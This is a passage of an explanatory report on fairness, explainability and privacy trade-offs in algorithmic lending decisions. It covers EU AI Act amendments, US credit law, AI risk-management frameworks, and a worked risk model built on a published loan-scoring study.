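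Disagreement between models is also weaker evidence of a wrong decision than it first appears. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong, because whichever answer is correct, at least 40 models give the other one. But this doesn't mean her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If she should have been refused, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that would have accepted her. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason to review her application.

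The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are a little more hopeful about counterfactuals. They set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, whose paper they don't discuss. In their view, information is useful for contesting a decision if it reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can meet that standard, for example by showing that an employer's model would have put a rejected candidate through to interview had she been white. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left discrimination aside, so the two papers are largely compatible.

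The right counterfactual is hard to get because many are true at once, and a company can choose a harmless one. A bank might tell an applicant about her debts without mentioning that she would also have received the loan if she belonged to another group. Checking one trait at a time isn't enough, because a model might reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Five traits with two values each give 31 combinations of changes to test. If ethnicity isn't an input, changing it will have no effect, even when postcode carries much of the same information.

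Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker. They accept that enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, so the number of questions would have to be limited. The conflict between explanation and secrecy would then be over how many questions an applicant may ask. For simple errors, such as an out-of-date debt figure, they recommend just showing applicants their records.

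The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, so a bank can probably comply with the GDPR by sending an applicant one that helps her plan her next application but gives her little reason to challenge the decision.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a bank has to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so error rates are easier to compare by sex or age.

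The bank could guess people's ethnicity from their surnames, but wrong guesses hide part of any bias. The lender in the invented table wrongly refuses 30% of its 40 creditworthy orange applicants and 60% of its 20 creditworthy blue ones. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of each group, and its wrong guesses have nothing to do with who is refused:

| Creditworthy applicants | Who they really are | Wrongly refused, on average |
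|---|---|---|
| Labelled orange | 32 orange, 4 blue | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Labelled blue | 16 blue, 8 orange | 12 of 24 (50%) |

The gap now looks like 17 percentage points, when it is really 30.

An exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed providers to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Providers are the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed. The exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems, so a bank that had bought its scoring model could not rely on it. Neither could the developer of a system outside the high-risk category.

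In 2026 the EU amended the Act. The Commission had proposed extending the exception to other organisations and systems and lowering the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January, EU data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported. Legislators accepted the extension but restored the stricter test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and they took effect on 27 July.

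The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and adds a new Article 4a. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now use sensitive data for bias testing, exceptionally, if they meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- They limit re-use, apply up-to-date security and privacy measures, and control and document access.
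- They do not transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- They record why they needed the data.

The calculation above would help a bank argue that guessing from surnames is not good enough. Two of the other conditions could hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a bank from giving its records to an outside auditor, who might instead have to write tests for the bank's staff to run, as Lighthouse did in Amsterdam. A correction can also reverse, as Amsterdam's did within months, so a bank that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to find out whether the correction still works a year later.

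Article 4a permits testing for bias but mostly doesn't require it. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to look for bias and address it. For everyone else who relies on the new permission, the article explicitly creates no obligation to test. A bank that tests voluntarily might produce evidence that a rejected applicant could use against it, which gives the bank a reason not to test.

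### When the high-risk duties apply

The amending law also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The dates are now:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
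| Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 (unchanged) |

Private organisations can keep using an older system without meeting these duties until its design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for years. Redesigning the model later to remove a bias might count as a significant change and bring all the duties into force, so the bank would have a reason to leave the bias in place.

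It is less clear whether the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies yet. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so the right should have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A rejected applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive until December 2027.

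Legislators attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's high-risk requirements excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that the EU had only given itself more time.

### Fairness left to technical standards

Even when all its duties apply, the AI Act will not specify which error rates a bank should equalise. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It also requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs. Davis and Schwemer found that the Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but places no fairness requirement on anyone. The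 final text dropped a fairness principle that Parliament had proposed. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical meaning of fairness to come from technical standards or from related duties, such as non-discrimination (Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026)).

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards, including a draft on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to demonstrate compliance another way.

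A standard could settle how to measure bias, how large a sample to use and what to document. It could also recommend a fairness criterion for a particular use, but it could not make incompatible criteria compatible. For now, a developer's best protection is probably to choose a criterion before seeing the results, write down the reasons and report the other measures.

Compliance with a standard would not protect a bank from a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. EU equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage. The bank can defend such a practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. A court might accept the use of debt levels but reject the use of postcodes. Because the test depends on whether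 a disadvantage is justified, it doesn't correspond exactly to any of the group fairness criteria.

### How US lending law compares

US lending law has had rules on both explanation and fairness since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't let the lender just say that the applicant fell short of the required score. The lender must give the reasons it actually used, whether a person or a model made the decision, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse it from doing so.

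The explanation can be very short, however. The official commentary on Regulation B advises against listing more than four reasons and doesn't require the lender to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. Under this rule, CK might have received a usable answer sooner, but it would probably have been less detailed than the Court of Justice required.

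The Act also forbids lenders from discriminating by traits such as race, religion and sex, which makes some fairness corrections unlawful. For example, a lender generally can't relax its cut-off for one racial group to equalise false positive rates, even if no other change would work as well. Regulation B also restricts lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions such as monitoring home loans and voluntary self-testing. Lenders and regulators have therefore often estimated race from names and addresses, and wrong guesses can hide part of a gap between groups, as they did in the surname example.

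How the law should treat neutral inputs is in dispute. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless the lender has a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Regulation B long recognised this doctrine. In April 2025 the President ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B. Under the Bureau's interpretation, lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy for race, but do not have to justify unequal results from neutral inputs. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

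The EU has made it easier to test for unequal results, while US federal policy has given lenders less reason to do so.

### Who decides

The law handles these conflicts in three ways, and some of them combine a fixed rule with room for judgement.

| Conflict | How the law handles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and model complexity | Fixed rule: complexity is no excuse | Legislators and courts |
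| Explanation and trade secrets or other people's data (EU) | Case-by-case balancing | Data protection authority or court |
| Bias testing and privacy (EU) | Fixed conditions, with judgement about strict necessity | The organisation first, subject to review |
| Equalising error rates and ignoring race (US lending) | Fixed rule against separate cut-offs | Legislators |
| Accuracy and unequal results from neutral inputs | Balancing in the EU; disputed in the US | Courts and regulators |
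| One fairness criterion and another | Mostly left open | The company, perhaps guided by standards |
| Accuracy and a simpler model | Mostly left open | The company |

The last two rows include the conflict with the strongest mathematical proof and the one that developers in the Australian interviews said they settled within their own project team. A bank can comply with every rule above and still have several lawful models to choose from, each of which wrongly refuses different people. The AI Act's risk-management duty will require providers of high-risk systems to assess the harm their choice could do, but it doesn't specify which of those people should bear it.

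## Risk frameworks that treat the requirements together

A bank that can lawfully choose between several models needs a way to compare them. One model may make loan refusals easier to explain while another reveals less about past borrowers, and explanation and privacy have no common unit. Risk frameworks are meant to solve this by restating each requirement as possible harms, which the bank can compare by likelihood, severity and who bears them.

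Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, restate Australia's eight principles in this way. Fairness, for example, addresses the risk of unfair treatment, and contestability the risk that people harmed by a decision have no recourse. For a lender, the restatement might look like this:

| Requirement | Possible harm | Who bears it | Evidence of how likely it is |
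|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | An applicant can't find a mistake in her file or plan her next application | Refused applicants | How often files contain errors, and whether applicants can use the letters |
| Fairness | Creditworthy people in one group are refused more often than those in another | Members of that group | Error rates for each group |
| Accuracy | The bank refuses people who would repay and lends to people who can't | Applicants and the bank | Tests on records not used in training |
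| Privacy | An outsider learns that someone once missed payments | Past borrowers | Simulated attacks on the model |

The restatement can change some of the meaning. Xia and colleagues describe transparency partly as a remedy for a lack of trust, but people who trust a bad model may be worse off. The same harm can also be counted twice, as it could with the published principles, because wrongly refusing a blue applicant belongs under both accuracy and fairness.

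The result also depends on whose harm the framework counts. In draft guidance announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, wants organisations to express technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms, which helps executives compare them with other business risks. But if a bank refuses a creditworthy applicant who says nothing and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, it loses only one customer. Frameworks written specifically for AI generally count the harm to the applicant as well.

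### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary and covers risks to individuals, organisations and society. It combines the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed earlier with four functions:

- Govern: assign responsibilities, write policies and decide how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Map: establish what the system is for, who could be affected and what could go wrong, then decide whether to go ahead.
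- Measure: test the system for the characteristics that matter in this setting.
- Manage: rank the risks, decide how to treat each one and keep monitoring.

Governing continues throughout the other three. At the bank, mapping might show that many blue applicants have thin credit files, and measuring would show how much this raises their false positive rate. Managing would mean choosing, for example, between a different model and manual review of thin files.

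NIST's chapter on trustworthiness says that the characteristics can conflict, for example accuracy with interpretability, or interpretability with privacy. According to the chapter, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the setting. NIST wants organisations to make the choice openly and be able to justify it. It doesn't prescribe how much risk they should tolerate, but it expects them to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because it is already causing severe harm.

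Like the EU expert group's procedure, the framework therefore helps organisations structure the decision but leaves it to them. This is hard to avoid in a document meant for every kind of organisation.

NIST is revising the framework. According to its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House instructed the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction doesn't name fairness, but it could affect that characteristic because NIST's definition of fairness refers to equity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions and is titled *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

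The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. The framework in OCC (2026) sets out how the agency's examiners should evaluate these banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, and includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. None of the framework's 16 components has fairness or explainability in its title, though lending discrimination would presumably come under the one on compliance.

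### The AI Act's risk-management duty

In the EU, risk management will be compulsory for providers of credit-scoring systems from December 2027. Article 9 of the AI Act requires them to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate those risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. They must repeat this throughout the system's life, using what they learn once it is in operation.

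Three of the Act's obligations on providers bear on conflicts between requirements. Providers must consider how the requirements interact and strike an appropriate balance in meeting them. They must also judge that the risk remaining from each hazard is acceptable, and that the overall remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, they must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. This makes it harder for a bank that builds its own model to calculate five fairness measures and then present the most favourable one as its original criterion.

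The Act does not define "acceptable" with a number or specify what an appropriate balance is. The duty also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a bank buys a sound model and then gives its loan officers two minutes to review each case, much of the resulting risk is outside the provider's control.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

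A more detailed procedure comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, divide trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency (which includes explainability), reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessment has six steps:

1. Rate the damage that a failure in each dimension could do as low, medium or high. A dimension rated low needs no further work. Reliability can't be rated low, because an application whose errors do not matter could be replaced by one that gives random answers.
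2. In the remaining dimensions, identify the specific risks and describe what level of remaining risk would be acceptable.
3. Choose criteria for checking this, with target ranges where possible, and justify them.
4. Document the measures taken and the test results.
5. Classify the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.
6. Examine conflicts across the dimensions and reach an overall judgement.

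In the last step, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy if the remaining risk is unacceptable in any dimension rated medium or high. If the risk is negligible in all of them, the application passes. Otherwise, it can pass only if the developer plausibly shows that conflicts make the remaining risks unavoidable and explains why one dimension took priority over another.

Poretschkin and colleagues use credit assessment as an example of how requirements can conflict. Leaving out sensitive or unnecessary personal data serves fairness and data protection but can reduce accuracy. They think it may be reasonable to accept worse performance for the sake of an interpretable model if even experts can't interpret the reliable one. Giving staff more power to intervene can create new ways to manipulate the system. Poretschkin and colleagues want someone in the organisation to have the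 authority to approve the balance between requirements and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

The rule usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer. A bank that wants to keep an opaque model has to show that the loss of explainability is unavoidable, and it can hardly do that without building a good scorecard to compare with the model. But "plausibly" is a fairly weak standard. An assessor might have accepted a claim from Amsterdam that the harm to parents was unavoidable.

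The procedure is also less suited to conflicts within a dimension. Equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates are both fairness criteria, so a bank would normally choose between them in the third step. By the time it compares dimensions, it may no longer be considering the criterion it rejected.

Poretschkin and colleagues set no numerical minimums, because a threshold that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another. An error matters much less in software that suggests how to finish a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. The rule against unacceptable risk is therefore only as strict as the organisation's own definition of "unacceptable", unless an outside assessor challenges that definition.

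### What the frameworks leave out

Xia and colleagues searched for AI risk assessment frameworks in November 2022 and analysed 16 from governments, companies and other organisations, including a draft of NIST's. They excluded academic proposals because they wanted frameworks in practical use. They found several gaps:

- Thirteen of the frameworks had a set procedure, and all 13 relied on questionnaires or checklists, so the results depended heavily on the assessor's own judgement.
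- Many listed their questions without considering how the answers affected each other. Only the EU's assessment list achieved some connection, because its online version changes later questions in response to earlier answers.
- Only two considered the risks that remain after a remedy or that the remedy itself creates, and both did so briefly. One simply asked whether there were any residual risks.
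- Four did not cover remedies at all.
- Only five explicitly included contestability, and few involved a wide range of people. In all 16, those responsible for AI governance assessed the work of development teams.

Neglecting side effects matters most for conflicts between requirements, because these conflicts often appear when fixing one problem makes another worse. Amsterdam's reweighting, for example, corrected for nationality but left parents worse off. Someone using a checklist with separate questions about nationality and family status would notice this only if they returned to the second question after fixing the first problem.

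Some of the same researchers later tried to connect the questions. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) took 382 questions from five frameworks, merged similar ones and revised the set further, ending with 245 questions in 26 risk categories. The questions have three levels, from general to specific, and the answers at a lower level together give a rough measure for the question above. Most are yes-or-no questions, so Lee and colleagues warn against box-ticking and want assessors to ask for evidence.

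This makes it easier to see whether a broad claim such as "the system is fair" is supported. It is less clear how it would reveal a conflict between requirements. A bank could truthfully answer that it tests for bias and minimises personal data, even if it keeps so little data that its bias tests are nearly useless.

### Bringing in the people affected

The people who judge how severe each harm is may not share the priorities of the people the system affects. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, reviewed 164 papers and found a heavy emphasis on governance, fairness and explainability. They cite earlier research suggesting that average users may care more about their safety and privacy.

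Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework*, propose to extend NIST's framework with people's values and needs. Their evaluation would combine four assessments:

| Assessment | What would go into it |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Measures of systemic, computational and human bias |
| Accuracy and robustness | Patterns of activity inside a neural network, compared with the levels that users and tasks require |
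| Effects of decisions | A simulation of the organisation and its surroundings, based on a diagram that users draw |
| People | Anonymous profiles of personality, social behaviour, technical awareness and motivation, and an evaluation of moral values |

Workshops and other joint design sessions would help set requirements and supply some of the data. The results would go into an evaluation module, which would record weaknesses, recalculate the level of each risk and suggest remedies. These could be technical changes or staff training, and human operators would choose among them.

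Kioskli and colleagues do not provide the formula for turning these inputs into a risk level. They give no weights for combining fairness with accuracy, no rule for converting a person's moral values into a number, and no procedure for when participants disagree. A bank could hold the workshops but could not calculate a score from the description. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on a working system.

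It also focuses more on users than on people subject to decisions. The users it names are mainly developers, operators, administrators and integrators, though it mentions sessions with citizens. Profiles of loan officers might help predict which of them will follow the model too readily, but would not show how much a refused applicant values an explanation. One stated aim is to optimise people's trust in the system, which would be desirable only if the system deserved that trust.

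The welfare surveys described earlier come closer to providing usable weights because they measured the rate at which people would trade speed against wrongful rejections, although the surveys had a different purpose. A bank could ask past applicants how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept in return for an explanation they could use. It would then have to decide whether to average those answers with everyone else's or give those answers priority, which is another judgement about fairness.

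### Five ways to resolve a trade-off

Once an assessment has found a conflict, someone has to settle it. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compare five approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant aspect | Let the most important requirement, or the cheapest to meet, override the others | No room for compromise |
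| Risk reduction | Give up some of one requirement to prevent a serious failure, then add safeguards | People may overlook risks, and the safeguards may be inadequate |
| Requirements engineering | Map how each possible model and type of data affects each requirement | The diagrams quickly become complicated |
| Weighted ranking | Score every option and choose the highest total | The scores and weights can be subjective |
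| Principlism | Override a requirement only under six conditions | Developers may interpret the conditions differently |

Their example of risk reduction is a bank that wants to keep impostors out of customers' accounts. It can make its login system more accurate by collecting images of customers' faces, which intrudes on their privacy, and then partly compensate by protecting the images better. For requirements engineering, they imagine a similar login system and list the options before anyone builds it. A neural network is 5% more accurate than an older kind of model but harder to explain. Using faces as well as voices adds 10% but requires more personal data. A team that compares these figures might notice what it would otherwise miss, that it could keep the explainable model and accept the loss of privacy, or give up explainability to protect privacy.

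Weighted ranking is the only one of the five that produces a single number. For each option,

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s measures how well the option does on one characteristic, converted to a common scale such as 0 to 1. Each w is the weight of that characteristic, and the weights add up to 1. The characteristics can be practical, such as a model's complexity, or philosophical, such as how egalitarian the outcome is. Sanderson and colleagues point out, though, that egalitarianism is hard to express as a precise number.

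The formula also lets a high score on one characteristic make up for a very low score on another. With equal weights, a model that scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for the fidelity of its explanations beats one that scores 0.5 and 0.6. The conversion to a common scale can matter as much as the weights. If the most accurate model always scores 1 and the least accurate 0, adding a much less accurate model to the list pushes the other models' accuracy scores closer together and can change which of those models ranks first overall.

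Principlism is the approach from medical ethics mentioned earlier. Before overriding one requirement for the sake of another, developers must be able to show that:

1. they have a stronger justification for the requirement they put first
2. overriding the other has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose
3. no morally better alternative exists
4. they infringe the other requirement as little as possible
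5. they minimise the harmful effects
6. they treat the people affected impartially.

Unlike the weighted formula, these conditions require the bank to look for a better option. If it wants to replace its scorecard with a neural network, the second condition requires evidence that the network is more accurate, and the third requires a serious attempt to improve the scorecard first. The first condition is harder to settle. A bank that wants the greatest total benefit may favour the network because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but one that gives priority to the worst-off may keep the scorecard if the network's mistakes fall mostly on people with few other ways to borrow.

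Sanderson and colleagues doubt that any one approach suits every organisation, and propose combining the five approaches in three steps. Developers first identify likely conflicts early in the design process, when the data or the type of model is still easy to change. They then use one or more of the approaches to decide which requirements take priority or how much weight each gets. Finally, they justify the decision and document it. The written justification lets an auditor or a refused applicant's lawyer see which interests the bank considered, though it doesn't make the decision right.

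### Do the frameworks change outcomes?

There is very little evidence that using any of these frameworks makes systems fairer, easier to understand or less harmful. Xia and colleagues describe the effectiveness of existing frameworks as unclear. When NIST published version 1.0 of its framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. Sanderson and colleagues offer an argument with examples, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is an assessment guide that does not compare systems built with and without it.

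Lee and colleagues used an early version of their question bank in interviews with eight AI project teams and a later version in a project that involved 28 companies. The participants' feedback helped to improve the questions, and the interviews helped to identify risks. This is reasonable evidence that people can use the tool, but it doesn't show whether using it led to fewer harmful mistakes.

In Amsterdam, reviews and a bias analysis before launch did not prevent new disparities in the pilot. The city measured these disparities, which a less careful city might never have noticed, and stopped the pilot.

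A convincing study would follow similar projects with and without a framework and compare their error rates, successful complaints and changes made after launch. This would be difficult because organisations that volunteer to use a framework are probably more careful to begin with.

### Are rights just another risk?

Some people object to the whole approach because it weighs rights against other things. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", which normally override appeals to the general benefit. If a bank turns a woman down because of her ethnicity, it wrongs her, even if this rarely happens or the model saved other customers money. A risk calculation can count both facts in the bank's favour, because a low probability reduces the expected harm and a large enough benefit outweighs it.

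The objection also applies to explanation. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who would have defaulted, then gives her a false reason. She may lose nothing that a risk assessor could measure, but she had a right to know how the bank reached its decision.

The usual reply is that an organisation can set minimum requirements before it weighs any trade-offs, and reject a design that fails one, whatever its other benefits. The frameworks already contain versions of this approach. Under Fraunhofer's rule, a good result in one dimension cannot compensate for an unacceptable risk in another. The AI Act bans uses in its highest risk category, as Lee and colleagues note. Under principlism, people can turn a general principle into a firm rule, such as a ban on using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets access to a resource.

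This answers the objection well when it is fairly clear what a right requires, as with a refused applicant's right to the true reason. It works less well for group fairness. A bank usually can't meet every fairness criterion exactly, so it would have to allow some gap, and justifying the size of that gap still means weighing harms against benefits. EU law on indirect discrimination requires similar weighing.

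Minimum requirements can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A ban on using group membership prevents some of the changes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed could improve both accuracy and equity. Someone may still think the ban is right, even though disadvantaged applicants might be among those it harms.

Decisions based on minimum requirements still involve probability. No bank can guarantee that every letter it sends will give the true reason, because staff make mistakes and software fails. The bank has to either tolerate a small failure rate or define the requirement as an action it takes, such as checking each reason against the model's calculation before sending the letter.

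## A risk model worked through for a lending decision

A bank needs measurements of several candidate designs to compare them by risk. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested six designs on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15.2% of the applicants defaulted within a year. Alcarva used postcodes and surnames to identify a historically marginalised "Group A", which made up 22.8% of applicants. These are imperfect guides to group membership, so the gaps between groups are approximate.

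The six designs are three kinds of model (logistic regression, gradient boosting and a neural network), each with and without a fairness method. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so the bank can read its weights directly. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Both it and the neural network are harder to follow.

| Design | AUC | Selection ratio | Extra wrongful refusals in Group A |
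|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 16.5 points |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 | 8.6 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.783 | 0.61 | 19.3 points |
| Gradient boosting, adversarially debiased | 0.765 | 0.84 | 10.4 points |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 20.5 points |
| Neural network, reject option | 0.774 | 0.81 | 11.2 points |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The plain logistic regression ranks about 73 in 100 such pairs correctly, and the plain neural network about 79. AUC doesn't depend on where the bank sets its cut-off, so it can't show how many people the bank would wrongly refuse.

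The selection ratio is Group A's approval rate divided by everyone else's. If the bank approves 60% of Group A and 80% of other applicants, the ratio is 0.75. The last column covers only creditworthy applicants, and is the model's refusal rate for Group A minus its rate for everyone else, in percentage points.

Reweighting works as it did in Amsterdam. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's internal calculations, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. The reject option changes some decisions about applicants close to the cut-off, without changing the network.

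The most accurate design has the worst ratio, but the fairness methods lower AUC by only 0.011 to 0.018. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. These results come from one lender's data, but Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, also found that fairness-aware models balanced fairness and accuracy better than traditional models on widely used credit datasets.

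### Problems in the published figures

Some of Alcarva's numbers are inconsistent. The ratio of 0.67 comes from approval rates of 11.4% for Group A and 17.1% for everyone else. But in the same table, the model approved 69.3% of creditworthy applicants outside Group A. Since roughly 85% of applicants repaid, that would mean it approved more than half of all applicants outside Group A, which contradicts the 17.1% rate. The other five ratios may have the same fault.

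The predicted probabilities also look poor. Alcarva measures them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The six designs score between 0.149 and 0.165, worse than the 0.129 from predicting a 15.2% risk for every applicant. A bank could not safely use these probabilities to set a cut-off or a price, but the AUCs are unaffected because they depend only on ranking.

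Finally, Alcarva attributes the gaps to proxies because group membership was not an input, but the logistic regression's published weights include one for group membership. Proxies may well have contributed anyway. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model could predict applicants' gender from financial and other non-sensitive inputs with an AUC of 0.65.

The AUCs, ratios and gaps are still useful for showing how a risk model works, but a real bank would have to replace them with its own.

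### People and harms

Besides likelihood and severity, safety engineers often specify the scenario in which a harm occurs, a scheme that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. The bank therefore narrows the harms described earlier to four events that it can count:

| Principle | Event | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and fairness | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid | Creditworthy applicants |
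| Accuracy | The bank grants a loan that the borrower can't repay | Applicants who would default |
| Explainability | A refused applicant can't use the reasons in her letter to check or contest the decision | Refused applicants |
| Privacy | An outsider learns a past borrower's financial history from the model | People in the training data |

The model lists wrongful refusal only once to avoid double counting, and the bank assesses fairness by comparing the results for the two groups. The third event covers only the lost chance to contest a refusal, because the refusal itself may already count under the first event. The model leaves out the bank's own losses so that they can't outweigh harm to applicants.

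The way an event is worded can change how risky it seems. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm may be improbable in a single interaction but very likely to affect someone during a year. If each of 20,000 past borrowers has a 0.1% chance of exposure, and the cases are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly be exposed. Multiplying the probability for one person by the number of people avoids this problem and gives an expected 20 people exposed.

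### Setting the minimum requirements

The bank sets two minimum requirements before comparing totals. The selection ratio must be at least 0.8, and every refused applicant must get specific reasons that the bank has checked against the model.

The 0.8 figure comes from US hiring guidelines, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Many software tools now apply it as a general test of fairness. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a US court to find unlawful disparate impact. Courts give more weight to statistical significance tests.

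One reason for the courts' preference is that a single decision can change the ratio substantially when the numbers are small. In an example from *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. The result also depends on whether approvals or refusals are counted. A bank that approves 72% of one group and 90% of another passes with an approval ratio of 0.8, even though it refuses the first group 2.8 times as often as the second.

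The rule is losing its official standing in the United States. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and the National Law Review reported a planned effective date of January 2027. In lending, the change to Regulation B that removed disparate-impact liability took effect on 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French financial supervisor, finds no apparent French or EU requirement for equal approval rates in finance. This minimum is therefore the bank's own choice, and the bank has to defend it.

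Chhun and colleagues argue that comparing approval rates makes sense only when the groups have fairly similar levels of risk. But requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 between the approval rates is less demanding than requiring equal rates. Suppose 20% of Group A and 14% of other applicants would default. A model that predicted default perfectly would approve 80% of Group A and 86% of the others, a ratio of 0.93, so the 0.8 floor leaves considerable room for real differences in risk.

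The plain versions of all three models fail, including the neural network with the highest AUC. The other three designs pass, some more clearly than others. Alcarva tested them on 4,000 applications. If they approve about three quarters of applicants, the plausible range from chance alone is roughly 0.77 to 0.85 for the reject-option network, which measured 0.81, about 0.80 to 0.88 for the debiased gradient boosting, and about 0.81 to 0.89 for the reweighted logistic regression. A bank that wanted the whole range above 0.8 would drop the network and hesitate over the gradient boosting.

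The network also has trouble meeting the second requirement. The reject option treats applicants near the cut-off differently according to their group. The bank might refuse a man outside Group A and approve a woman in Group A with the same score. In an honest letter, the bank would have to tell him that his group made the difference. Chhun and colleagues note that such open use of group membership can also raise legal questions. The bank therefore drops this design.

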